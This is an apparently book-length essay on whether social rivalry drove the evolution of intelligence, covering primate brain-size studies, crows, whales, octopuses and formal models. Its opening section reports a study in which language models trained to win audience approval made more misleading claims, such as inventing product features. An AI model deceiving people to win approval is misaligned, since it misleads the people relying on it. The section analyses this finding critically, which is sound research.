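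### Language models that compete for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models compete for an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In the sales task, a model received a product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to produce pitches like the one most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

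The table shows the results of the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the untrained one. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
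| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78. The gains in appeal carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

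El and Zou conclude that competitive success trades off against honesty, but their evidence for a direct trade-off is weaker than their evidence that deception rose. In the first version of the training, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 57% while its win rate barely changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Most of the increases in deception are also small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

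The experiment resembles sexual selection in that the competitors never confront each other and succeed only by pleasing a third party. But the simulated audience never changed, much like a fixed reward in training, so the experiment corresponds to Lande's model with *B* set to zero. A fixed audience can produce exaggeration but not Fisher's runaway. Something closer to a runaway might occur if the audience also learned from the winning messages and came to prefer more extreme ones.

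Like the peahen, the simulated customers could judge only by what they were shown. They saw the pitches but not the product description, so they could not check the claims or punish false ones. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and regulators can fine the seller. Lachmann and colleagues' account of sparrows suggests that an audience with such powers could keep competition honest at little cost, but El and Zou did not test such an audience.

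## Whether social life predicts brain size and cognition

If social rivals drove the evolution of intelligence, species with more demanding social lives should have larger brains and do better on tests of learning and reasoning. Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those with a higher neocortex ratio lived in larger groups, which fits this prediction. Later researchers with more species and better statistics have not agreed on whether the pattern holds.

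### Fruit or company

One early dispute was about mating systems. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien's account of how her research began, describes two studies that compared different species and reached opposite results. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other in species where several males and females live and mate together. Each result counted as support for the social brain hypothesis, because biologists can argue that either system is more demanding.

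DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used a much larger sample of more than 140 species. After controlling for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size. They took this as support for the ecological view.

Defenders of the social brain hypothesis accept the link with diet but argue that social life makes a larger brain useful, while fruit supplies the energy it needs. A correlation cannot distinguish these two roles. But if social life created the need for larger brains, group size should still predict brain size among species with similar diets, and DeCasien and colleagues found that it did not.

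Another objection is that many large samples use the volume of the inside of the skull, which is easy to measure in museum specimens, instead of the volume of the brain. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* points out that this space also contains fluid. Its volume is typically 5–10% larger than the brain's, and the paper argues that it gives noisier correlations with behavior.

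### The same species, different answers

Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested how much the choice of data matters by running the same analysis on two collections of primate behavior data, one compiled by Isler and the other by Charles Nunn and Carel van Schaik. The brain measurements came from the same source each time. The possible predictors were diet, group size, home range (the area an animal or group regularly uses), whether the species is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground.

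| Species included | Predictors of brain size, Isler's data | Predictors of brain size, Nunn and van Schaik's data |
|---|---|---|
| All available | Home range, daytime activity | Home range |
| Only those in both collections | Diet | Home range |
| Different species in each | Diet | None |
| Only those in a 1981 set of brain measurements | Group size, diet | Group size, diet |

The last row shows the best-fitting combination of predictors, because the sample was too small for the method used in the other rows. This row matters because the 1981 measurements by Heinz Stephan and colleagues have been the main basis for the claim that group size predicts brain size. Powell and colleagues used skull volumes for these species too, and group size still emerged as a predictor. Noise in the skull volumes therefore can't fully explain why group size stops being a predictor in larger samples, and the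 choice of species must be part of the reason.

The two collections produced different results even when they covered the same species. One reason is that behavior varies so much within a species. Yellow baboon groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals in a single study population, so the "typical" group size depends on which groups a researcher watched. Total brain size also combines parts that can evolve in opposite directions. Primates active by day have relatively large visual areas and small areas for smell, so a change in lifestyle can reorganize the brain without much effect on its total size.

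Social life and ecology are also hard to separate. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) found that most of the social and ecological variables for primates collapsed into a single dimension. If species with large groups also tend to have large home ranges, small errors in the data can determine which of the two appears to be the better predictor. For birds, *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* (2022) likewise reports that different modeling choices could have led to several contradictory conclusions.

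Home range was the most consistent predictor of brain size in Powell and colleagues' analyses, but they warn against treating it as the true cause. They conclude that social life may still have shaped primate intelligence, but that the correlation between brain size and group size is not robust enough to support this claim.

### Brains that lag behind

Standard methods also treat brains as if they adapted instantly to a change in diet. Suppose leaf-eating favors smaller brains, and one lineage switched from fruit to leaves 20 million years ago and another only 2 million years ago. The second may still have a brain nearly as large as a fruit-eater's. The usual analysis classes both as leaf-eaters, so the recent switch makes diet look less important than it is.

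Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, instead modeled brains that move gradually toward the best size for a species' way of life. Over a short time *dt*, the logarithm of brain size, *y*, changes by

*dy* = −*α*(*y* − *θ*)*dt* + *b dx* + *σ dB*

Here *θ* is the optimum for the species' diet and social life, and *α* is the rate at which brain size approaches it. The term *b dx* is the immediate effect of a change in log body mass, and *σ dB* is random variation. On average, a species covers half the remaining distance to its optimum in ln(2)/*α* years. If this half-life were 5 million years, the lineage that switched early would have covered 94% of the distance, and the one that switched late only 24%.

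This can change the result. Among lemurs and their close relatives, the link between diet and brain size disappears under the standard assumptions. When Grabowski and colleagues estimated the rate of adaptation, they found a half-life of 4.4 million years and an optimal brain 28% smaller for leaf-eaters. (The model that fit this group best, however, left out diet and used mating system, group size and daytime activity.)

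For primates as a whole, they had complete data on 128 species. Their best model combined diet, mating system and group size, which together explained 31% of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size. One of the largest increases in brain size accompanied a change from a mating system in which females live apart and a male's range overlaps with several of theirs to one in which several males and females live and mate in one group. Among species that are not specialized leaf-eaters, the model predicts brains three times as large under the second system as under the first if each lasted for the whole 73 million years of the primate family tree.

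Leaf-eating had the opposite effect. Among species with several males and females in a group, the model predicts brains almost 50% smaller in leaf-eaters over the same period, although the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate. Monkeys and apes probably descend from fruit-eaters, so Grabowski and colleagues think that leaf-eaters' brains became relatively smaller, perhaps because a large digestive system takes energy that the brain could have used. If they are right, diet can predict brain size even if finding fruit never selected for greater intelligence. But they accept that fruit-eating may have kept brains large in the lineages that kept eating fruit.

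A doubling of group size predicted a 2.7% decrease in brain size. This effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives, in which a doubling predicted a 17% decrease. The kind of society a primate lives in therefore seems to matter more than the size of its group.

The social result is less certain, though, because it depends on whether the model includes diet. In monkeys and apes, brains grew fastest in species that live in harems and don't specialize in leaves. When Grabowski and colleagues left diet out of the model, a switch from groups with several males to harems instead predicted slower growth.

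The estimated half-life for all primates was about 190 million years, much longer than primates have existed. In effect, brain sizes in different kinds of society have kept diverging without getting close to an optimum. This pattern could come from an arms race, in which cleverer rivals keep raising the optimum, or from a very slow approach to a fixed optimum. The model also can't show whether brains grew in one kind of society or shrank in another, because the data come only from living species.

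### Carnivores and mole-rats

If social life affects brain size in general, the effect should also appear outside the primates. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) compared 83 primate species and 85 carnivore species, measuring social life by group size and a four-step scale from solitary to always social. In primates, diet was the most consistent predictor of brain size, but there was also some support for an effect of social life. In carnivores, home range mattered most and social life did not seem to matter, perhaps because few carnivores are very social.

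Conclusions drawn from a few social species can mislead, as cats show. Sakai, Arsznov and colleagues (2016), in *Big Cat Coalitions*, examined the skulls of 13 species and found no link between social life and relative brain size. Only two of the species, lions and cheetahs, are social. Lions had the largest front part of the brain for their size, while cheetahs, whose males often form small groups, had the smallest. Female lions had a larger front region than males, although it is the males that leave home and team up to take over other prides. This doesn't fit well with the idea that contests between coalitions demand the most brainpower.

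African mole-rats allow a cleaner comparison because they all live underground and eat the buried parts of plants. Some species are solitary, while in others most offspring stay with the family and help, and often only one pair breeds. Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018), in *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats*, measured the brains of 11 species and counted their neurons. Social species had no advantage on any measure. The forebrain, which supports flexible behavior, had more neurons in solitary species, probably because they have larger bodies. Naked mole-rats, whose colonies have up to 295 members, had the fewest neurons, even after accounting for body size.

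Kverková and colleagues think this result favors rivalry as the explanation in other animals. Social mole-rats recognize each other as individuals, form lasting pairs, cooperate and share child care, but none of this has given them larger brains. They seem to lack Machiavellian scheming. A helper that outwits its relatives gains little if it can't breed, and harming them reduces how many copies of its genes they pass on.

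Kverková and colleagues acknowledge that this inference is indirect. Social mole-rats tend to live in harsher places with less food, which may have kept their bodies and brains small. In some of the social species, helpers have a better chance of breeding, so they could gain more from scheming. Yet these species had no larger brains relative to body size than the species in which breeding is most restricted.

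### Testing what animals can do

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with brain size by testing animals directly. *The evolution of self-control* (2014), by MacLean, Hare and colleagues, reports that diet predicted primates' success on the transparent-cylinder test of self-control, but group size did not. How a group is organized may matter more than its size. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* cites evidence that primates whose groups often split up and re-form have better self-control than those in stable groups.

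Larger groups may also improve social skills without much improving other cognitive skills. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013) reports this pattern in a comparison of six species.

The broadest evidence for the social view comes from Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*. They collected 584 effect sizes from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals. Effect sizes put the strength of each relationship on a common scale so that researchers can average them. They found support for the hypothesis in comparisons between and within species, and in studies of how animals develop. The effects did not differ significantly between brain measurements and behavioral tests, or between captive and wild animals.

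This makes it unlikely that the whole relationship comes from a few unusual studies, but it does not settle the dispute over primate brains. According to *Whatever you want* (2019), most studies of primate brain evolution have used one of only two sets of brain measurements, so several positive results may partly repeat the same evidence. An average can also be too high if researchers don't publish unsuccessful tests. Mizuno examined 28 papers containing meta-analyses of animal cognition and warns that studies in this field rarely report null results and that meta-analyses sometimes overlook the resulting bias.

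The research also covers animal groups unevenly. Szabo and Ringler (2025) note in *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* that it has concentrated on primates, rodents, and songbirds and their relatives, with very little on reptiles. They cite a comparison of lizards and snakes in which the solitary species had larger brains.

### Magpies in large and small groups

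Comparing members of one species avoids many of these difficulties, because they share nearly all their ancestry and have similar diets. Benjamin Ashton and colleagues tested wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds on self-control, spatial memory, learning which color marked a reward, and relearning when the colors switched. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and birds in larger groups did better overall. Differences in food intake, body size or fear of new objects did not explain this.

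The researchers also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. The link between group size and test performance emerged only as the birds got older, which suggests that living in a large group helps a magpie's abilities develop. This result does not show that large groups select for genes that make magpies cleverer. Selection could still play a part, since females that did better on the tests raised more young, but it would change later generations only if some of the differences in the females' performance were heritable.

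*Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) later examined interactions within groups in the same population. The researchers spent 765 hours recording which birds fought, chased, called together or played. They then gave each bird a wooden block with two covered wells. The lids were different shades of one color, and only one shade hid cheese. A bird passed once it chose correctly in 10 of 12 consecutive trials.

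Birds in larger groups again learned faster, but only in an analysis limited to birds whose groups had stayed about the same size for years. Magpies attacked more often learned faster during the breeding season, while those involved in aggression with more of their groupmates learned more slowly all year. A bird that is often attacked may have more need to learn which calls and postures signal a threat. Speechley and colleagues also consider whether stress is the explanation, or whether birds that can't keep good feeding spots have to be more resourceful.

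This is some of the most direct evidence on competition, but it only partially supports Humphrey's account. He expected clever animals to outdo their rivals, but in this study the better learners were often the victims. Magpies also don't seem to scheme much. In over ten years, the researchers had never seen members of a group steal food from each other. Friendly interactions between adults were too rare to analyze, so the study could not compare the effects of rivalry and friendship.

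### Looking for rivalry itself

Even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size would not show that competition was responsible. A monkey that moves from a troop of 10 to a troop of 50 has more competitors to outwit, more relationships to maintain and more skilled adults to learn from, and all three could favor intelligence. Mating systems have the same drawback as a measure of competition, because several males in a group may compete for mates but may also form alliances and defend the group together.

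Tests that separate competitive skills from cooperative ones could help. Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control task performance*, gave free-ranging Japanese macaques a simulated cooperative task, in which they had to use a social cue, and a simulated competitive task, in which they had to notice where someone was looking. Macaques with better-connected grooming partners did no better on either. However, the monkeys chose correctly only 56% of the time on both tasks, compared with 50% for guessing, so the tasks may have been too hard to reveal differences. The well-connected monkeys did better on the cylinder test of self-control, but self-control may have helped them become well connected.

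Relatedness may be a better measure of rivalry than group size, because close relatives have more reason to cooperate. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* cites evidence that brains are particularly large in species whose groups contain few close relatives. This fits the Machiavellian account and the mole-rat results. Byrne and Corp's finding that primates with a larger neocortex deceive more often also fits the Machiavellian account, but neither correlation shows that rivalry came before larger brains.

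Most of these studies also leave out rivals from other groups. *Napoleonic intelligence* argues that the social intelligence hypothesis should include the demands of dealing with them. Two species may both live in groups of 30, even if one rarely meets its neighbors and the other fights them every week. By group size, the two would count as equally social, although Alexander's theory of human evolution predicts that the difference in how they deal with neighbors matters most.

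## Intelligence in crows, parrots, whales and octopuses as a test

Nearly all monkeys and apes have rivals of their own species, so comparing them with each other cannot show whether intelligence requires such rivals. Animals that evolved intelligence separately provide a better test. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages independently develop similar abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago, according to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system.

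If rivalry within a species is necessary for intelligence, no solitary lineage should have become intelligent, and a single clear exception would refute the claim. Examples of intelligent animals that live in groups can't prove it, because their intelligence may have evolved for some other reason.

### Planning in crows and ravens

The crow family, or corvids, includes ravens and jays. Bräuer and colleagues report that western scrub jays hide food to eat later, steal from each other's stores and take precautions against thieves. Hiding food favors a good memory for places, which fits the ecological view, but it also favors the ability to outwit rivals.

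Tests with tools have less to do with rivals. *What can associative learning do for planning?* describes an experiment by Kabadayi and Osvath in which ravens learned to get a reward by dropping a stone into a device or giving a bottle cap to a person. The ravens later chose between one useful object and three useless ones, and could use their choice only after a delay. A raven that took the useful object may have been planning ahead, or it could have simply picked the object it associated with food, because the ravens had already handled the useless objects and had never got food with them.

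Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, made this shortcut harder to use. They taught crows to push meat out of a tube with a stick, collapse a platform with a stone, and operate a food dispenser with a hook. In each trial, a crow looked at one of these devices for a minute and then moved to a compartment where it couldn't see the device. Five minutes later, it could choose a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple, which crows like less than meat. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the device with whatever it had chosen.

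After the crows practiced this routine with the tube, the researchers tested them with the other two devices. A crow that chose the object it had most often used to get food would have taken the stick, which was now useless. Nine crows began the training and four reached the test. Those four chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of 10 trials, while guessing would average 2.

The crows never took the apple or the ball, so they may have been choosing among only three objects. Three of the four crows still did better than chance on that assumption. Boeckle and colleagues can't completely rule out some form of associative learning, and suggest a further test in which someone removes the device in front of the crow before it chooses. If the crow still takes the matching tool, it probably isn't planning.

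### Small brains with many neurons

A crow's brain is much smaller than an ape's, which makes these abilities surprising. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, offers an explanation. Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

*Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reports on a study of 28 bird species. The pallium, a part of the forebrain involved in advanced learning, had up to 3.14 billion neurons in parrots and up to 2.17 billion in songbirds. The whole human brain has about 86 billion. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the research, suggests that flight favored light brains with small, tightly packed neurons, which may also communicate faster.

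These neurons seem to matter for behavior. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, estimated neuron numbers for 111 bird species and found that species with more neurons in the pallium were more innovative. But neuron counts don't show why selection favored so many neurons.

### Bonds, flocks, long lives or hidden food

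Large flocks are the least likely explanation for intelligence in birds. Basava and colleagues cite studies in which birds that live in groups of about 5 to 30 had larger brains for their size than solitary birds or birds in large groups. A bird in a flock of thousands has many competitors but may not know any of them as individuals.

Pair bonds fit the evidence better, since Dunbar and Shultz found larger brains in birds that form them. Corvids form lasting bonds, but they also live for more than 15 years and practice extractive foraging, getting food out of places such as shells or crevices, so they can't show which of these traits mattered most for intelligence. Among parrots, as among birds in general, species with larger brains live longer, but this may be because clever birds are better at avoiding danger.

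New Caledonian crows' skill with tools suggests that food was important in the evolution of intelligence, and jays' precautions against thieves suggest that rivals were too. But neither shows that the ability first evolved for its current use.

### Whales in mid-sized groups

*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) reports that toothed whales, which include dolphins, have the largest brains for their body size after humans. Many live in complex societies, so researchers have often treated them as a second example, after primates, of social life driving the evolution of intelligence.

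Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) tested this idea on 46 species of whales and dolphins. Brains were largest in species with mid-sized groups, smaller in those that form "mega-pods" of dozens to hundreds, and smallest in those that researchers usually see alone or in temporary gatherings. Fox and colleagues suggest that stable groups of moderate size favor intelligence because their members know each other and interact regularly.

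The differences are uncertain, however. In Fox and colleagues' model, species with mid-sized groups have brains about 35% larger than mostly solitary species of the same body mass, but the 95% interval runs from 5% smaller to 91% larger. The result also depends on how one corrects for body size. Brain size does not increase with body size in a simple way across whales, and the pattern disappeared when they used a standard ratio of actual to expected brain size.

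They also scored each species on its range of social behavior, including alliances, care of others' young, play, complex calls and group hunting. Species with larger brains had higher scores, even after a correction for how much researchers had studied each species, but they also ate more kinds of prey. Because group hunting is both a social skill and a way of getting food, the score can't separate the social explanation from the ecological one.

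How a whale hunts may also limit its brain size. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* proposes that dolphins' brains use so much energy that dolphins can make only shorter, shallower dives than other toothed whales. Species that feed at great depths might therefore have smaller brains regardless of their social lives.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Barton warned in Scientific American against inferring causes from Fox and colleagues' correlations. Their analysis is also consistent with large brains allowing whales to develop more varied social behavior and diets. Even if social life enlarged whales' brains, the study provides little evidence that rivalry in particular was responsible. Most of the behaviors in the social score are cooperative, and none of the categories covers deceiving or outwitting companions. The score counts male alliances to gain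 access to females as cooperation, although these males are also competing with other males.

### Clever animals that live alone

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, mollusks related to snails. Most live only six months to two years and don't care for their young, and many die after breeding once. Yet an octopus has up to 500 million neurons, according to *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019).

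Octopuses also behave flexibly. They can unscrew jars to reach prey, and can pull an L-shaped food container out of a crevice whichever way the container is facing. Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells and assemble them into a shelter when they need one. They may be planning ahead, or they may carry the shells because shells once saved them from a predator. Amodio and colleagues caution that researchers have rarely tested what kind of thinking lies behind such behavior.

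Basava and colleagues asked which cephalopods have the largest brains. They read 3,933 papers to collect data on all 79 species with usable measurements of adult brains, and registered their predictions before analyzing the data. Under the asocial brain hypothesis, brains should be larger where food is rich and takes skill to get, while living with others should make little difference or be associated with smaller brains.

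The main measures of habitat were depth and whether a species lives near the seafloor or in open water. Shallow water and the seafloor generally provide more food and more varied prey. The table shows estimated effects on brain size after accounting for body length, shared ancestry and research effort. The effects are in standard deviations of log brain volume, and the depth effects are for an increase of one standard deviation in log depth.

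| Factor | Effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living near the seafloor instead of in open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Living in schools instead of alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

As predicted, species near the seafloor and in shallower water had larger brains, and schooling species did not. The estimate for schooling was similar among the 54 species of squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives, so octopuses alone do not explain that result.

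The prediction about social life was easy to meet, though, because only a clear positive link would have contradicted it. Most of the other variables Basava and colleagues planned to test, such as the length of the juvenile period, had too much missing data to give reliable results. Brain volume is also an incomplete measure for octopuses, which have up to 60% of their neurons outside the brain, mostly in their arms.

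Basava and colleagues leave open whether rich habitats caused larger brains. Cephalopods with larger brains may have been better able to move into such habitats, as larger-brained birds seem to have done in variable climates. Alternatively, habitat may correlate with some other trait that evolved together with brain size.

Their measure of social life is also a poor test of Humphrey's theory. Squid schools are anonymous and lack the lasting relationships of a monkey troop. So the fact that schooling squid don't have larger brains doesn't show what would happen if cephalopods had to deal with the same clever rivals for years. Octopuses are still relevant, because they became clever without having to deal with such rivals.

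### Losing the shell

Amodio and colleagues propose that cephalopods became intelligent because they lost their protective outer shell. About 530 million years ago, their snail-like ancestors began to use the shell for buoyancy. Around 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish and disappeared in those of octopuses. Without an outer shell, these animals could live in many more places, including crevices, but fish and other predators could eat them more easily. In this account, predators and complicated ways of feeding selected for intelligence, and predators also kept lives short by favoring early breeding.

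Living species provide some support for the link between predators and short lives. Nautiluses, which kept their outer shell, live up to 20 years and breed repeatedly. Some octopuses in the deep sea, where predators are scarce, guard their eggs for more than four years.

The link between predators and intelligence is weaker. Several groups of sea slugs and their relatives also lost their shells, but they evolved defenses such as poison instead of large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods took a different path because they already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, which made better thinking a practical defense for them. This is plausible, but it means that danger alone was not enough to produce intelligence. In killifish, predators seem to have favored smaller brains in males, so the effect of danger may depend on what other defenses an animal has.

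The fossil record hasn't settled the matter. *‘Arm brains’ (axial nerves) of Jurassic coleoids*, a study of fossil cephalopod nerves, suggests that changes in movement, habitat and the senses contributed as well as predators, but states that there is no satisfying answer yet.

If predators drove the evolution of cephalopod intelligence, octopuses are an exception to the Machiavellian account but not to the broader idea that opponents make animals clever. An octopus has to deceive fish, seabirds and dolphins, which hunt in different ways. Its predators may also have evolved in response, although such an arms race would not require either side to recognize individuals on the other.

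### Octopuses that are not quite alone

Some octopuses are less solitary than researchers used to think. Amodio and colleagues cite populations in which octopuses live in dens close together and interact often. In one species, the larger striped Pacific octopus, mates sometimes share a den and food.

Cephalopods also compete for mates. A small male mourning cuttlefish can display to a female with one side of his body while the other side imitates a female's colors, which deceives a rival male. Researchers have seen this only when there was one female and one rival, perhaps because a second rival could detect the deception. Male algae octopuses avoid guarding a mate when larger males are nearby. Cannibalism makes such encounters dangerous, and Basava and colleagues found reports of it in 21 of the 79 species they studied.

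Such contests could have selected for quick decisions and flexible tactics. Basava and colleagues found somewhat larger brains in 11 species that tolerate others nearby without forming schools, but the interval for the difference just included zero and the group was very mixed. Octopuses therefore aren't a perfect example of intelligence without social competition. But brief fights over mates are very different from a lifetime of politics in a troop, and nobody has shown that these fights matter more to octopuses than finding food and avoiding predators.

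### What clever loners rule out

The table below uses Amodio and colleagues' comparison of cephalopods with three groups of clever vertebrates.

| | Cephalopods | Corvids | Whales and dolphins | Apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bonds | None | With a mate | With several companions | With several companions |
| Extractive foraging | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lifespan | 0.5–2 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years | Over 40 years |
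| Parental care | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger from predators | High | Limited | Limited | Limited |

None of the factors in the table is present in all four groups. The entries are broad generalizations and the animals' abilities are not equal, but it is hard to defend any single factor as a requirement for intelligence. An animal can become considerably more intelligent than its relatives without living among familiar rivals. Cephalopods do compete for mates and hide from predators, though, so this doesn't show that intelligence can evolve without any competition.

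Human intelligence may still have required rivals within the group, and no octopus has developed anything like language or science. But octopuses also lack teachers, since most never meet their parents, and what an octopus discovers is usually lost when it dies. The difference between octopuses and humans therefore supports the cultural view at least as well as the Machiavellian one. Crows and dolphins have both companions and rivals but haven't developed human-like minds, so social competition alone isn't enough to produce them.

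### How hard intelligence is to evolve

If several lineages evolved intelligence independently, it may be fairly easy to evolve. Some writers have argued that engineers should therefore be able to build it too. Shulman and Bostrom examined this argument in 2012, and their analysis is still useful for judging how much the evolution of intelligence depended on luck, although progress in AI now provides more direct evidence of what engineers can build.

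Human evolution is weak evidence by itself about how easily intelligence evolves, because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligent life appeared on only one in a trillion planets with life, anyone who wondered about this would be on one of those planets. Humans would therefore find that intelligence had evolved on Earth whether it was easy or almost impossible.

Crows and octopuses are different, because humans could have existed without them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the reasoning with echolocation, the use of echoes to find objects. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and we initially consider both possibilities equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, finding clever animals outside the human lineage is evidence that such cleverness is not extremely hard to evolve.

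This reasoning treats us as a random sample from all observers of our kind, which Shulman and Bostrom call the self-sampling assumption. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which says that our existence is evidence for theories with more observers like us. If this is correct, intelligence almost certainly isn't extremely hard to evolve, whatever we learn about octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people would object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

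Convergence leaves several ways in which luck could have been important:

- All of these animals evolved on the same planet and inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor. If nerve cells, or some obscure gene needed for later intelligence, were extremely unlikely to evolve, every lineage benefited from the same luck.
- An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never develop into a human-like mind. Chess programs beat people at chess, for example, but one can't easily adapt their methods to most other tasks.
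- Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, so the last stage may have been the hardest. However, the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so, for instance by driving them extinct or taking over their way of life.

Shulman and Bostrom use the timing of evolution to limit how much luck the last stage could have involved. They define a hard step as one that would, on average, take longer than the period in which Earth can support life. On planets where every such step succeeds in time, the steps tend to be spread over billions of years. Two of them are therefore unlikely to fall within the roughly 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. The argument assumes that each step is equally likely to happen at any time once the previous one is complete. It still allows for one very unlikely step in the human lineage, which could have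 involved rivals, culture or something else.

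## Whether competition can produce a human-sized brain in formal models

Researchers can use mathematical models to study the role of rivalry in human brain evolution, since they can't rerun that evolution without rivals to see whether brains still triple in size. In a model, they decide what the animals compete for and how much of a burden a large brain is. The results can't show what really happened, but they can show whether rivalry could have been enough, and under what conditions.

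Formal models give conflicting results. In one, competition sets off rapid growth in mental ability. In another, which accounts for the energy that real brains use, competition produces either brains and bodies unlike ours or arms races that collapse.

### Males that copy each other's tricks

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates populations of 50 to 150 animals in which males use learned tricks to compete for mates. Males occasionally invent tricks, copy them from each other and forget them. How much a male can learn depends on two inherited traits, learning ability (how easily he picks up a trick) and cerebral capacity (roughly how many tricks his brain can hold). Both traits start at zero, and higher values of either lower an animal's chance of surviving to adulthood.

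Each trick has a value, and a male's score *m* is the total value of the tricks he knows. The chance that male *i* beats male *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.5(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)))

A male whose score is two points higher than his rival's wins 73% of their contests. If both males learn another trick of equal value, he still wins 73%. Only tricks that a rival doesn't know give a male an advantage, so this part of Humphrey's loop is an assumption of the model, not a result. The reward for winning is large. Depending on the run, a male that wins every contest gets up to 5, 10 or 20 times as many matings as one that wins half.

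Despite these rewards, the abilities to learn and store tricks barely increase at first. A male gains nothing unless it has both abilities, and even then it needs another male to copy. Mutations that increase only one trait therefore tend to die out. This dormant phase typically lasts 5,000 to 25,000 generations, and is shorter in larger populations because more mutations appear in them.

Once some males can copy tricks, the tricks persist in the population, so learning and remembering them becomes more useful. Both abilities then rise rapidly, reaching high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. Gavrilets and Vose call this a cognitive explosion. It ends in a saturation phase, when the extra matings no longer make up for the lower survival.

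This ceiling is little evidence about the size of real brains, because Gavrilets and Vose capped cerebral capacity at 16, 32 or 64 and the simulated animals often came close to the cap. In one set of runs with a cap of 64, average capacity reached 57.0 when the most successful males could get 20 times the usual number of matings, and 47.5 when they could get five times. Learning ability stopped much further from its maximum, at 0.30 to 0.36 out of 1, which is clearer evidence that the survival penalty for these traits was holding the animals back. That penalty was fairly mild, however, since the model's formula gives an animal with the maximum of both traits a 78% chance of reaching adulthood.

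The model therefore shows that rivalry can start a runaway process, but not that it would stop at a human-sized brain. At 23 years per generation, the explosion would last roughly 115,000 to 230,000 years. Human brain growth took much longer overall, although parts of it may have been this fast. Gavrilets and Vose did not try to explain why the process happened only in humans.

### Larger brains and simpler tricks

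In this model, the tricks in circulation became simpler, even though complex tricks tend to be more valuable. Simple tricks are easier to copy, so they spread within a few lifetimes, while natural selection takes many generations to favor males that can learn complex ones. The males ended up with large collections of simple tricks, which is rather different from the powers of reasoning that Humphrey wanted to explain.

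Markov and Markov argue that the model is really about culture, because the runaway depends on how much there is to copy. Any skill could start the runaway if it is hard enough to learn and helps animals reproduce. On this reading, the model supports the learned-skills account of intelligence as well as the Machiavellian one.

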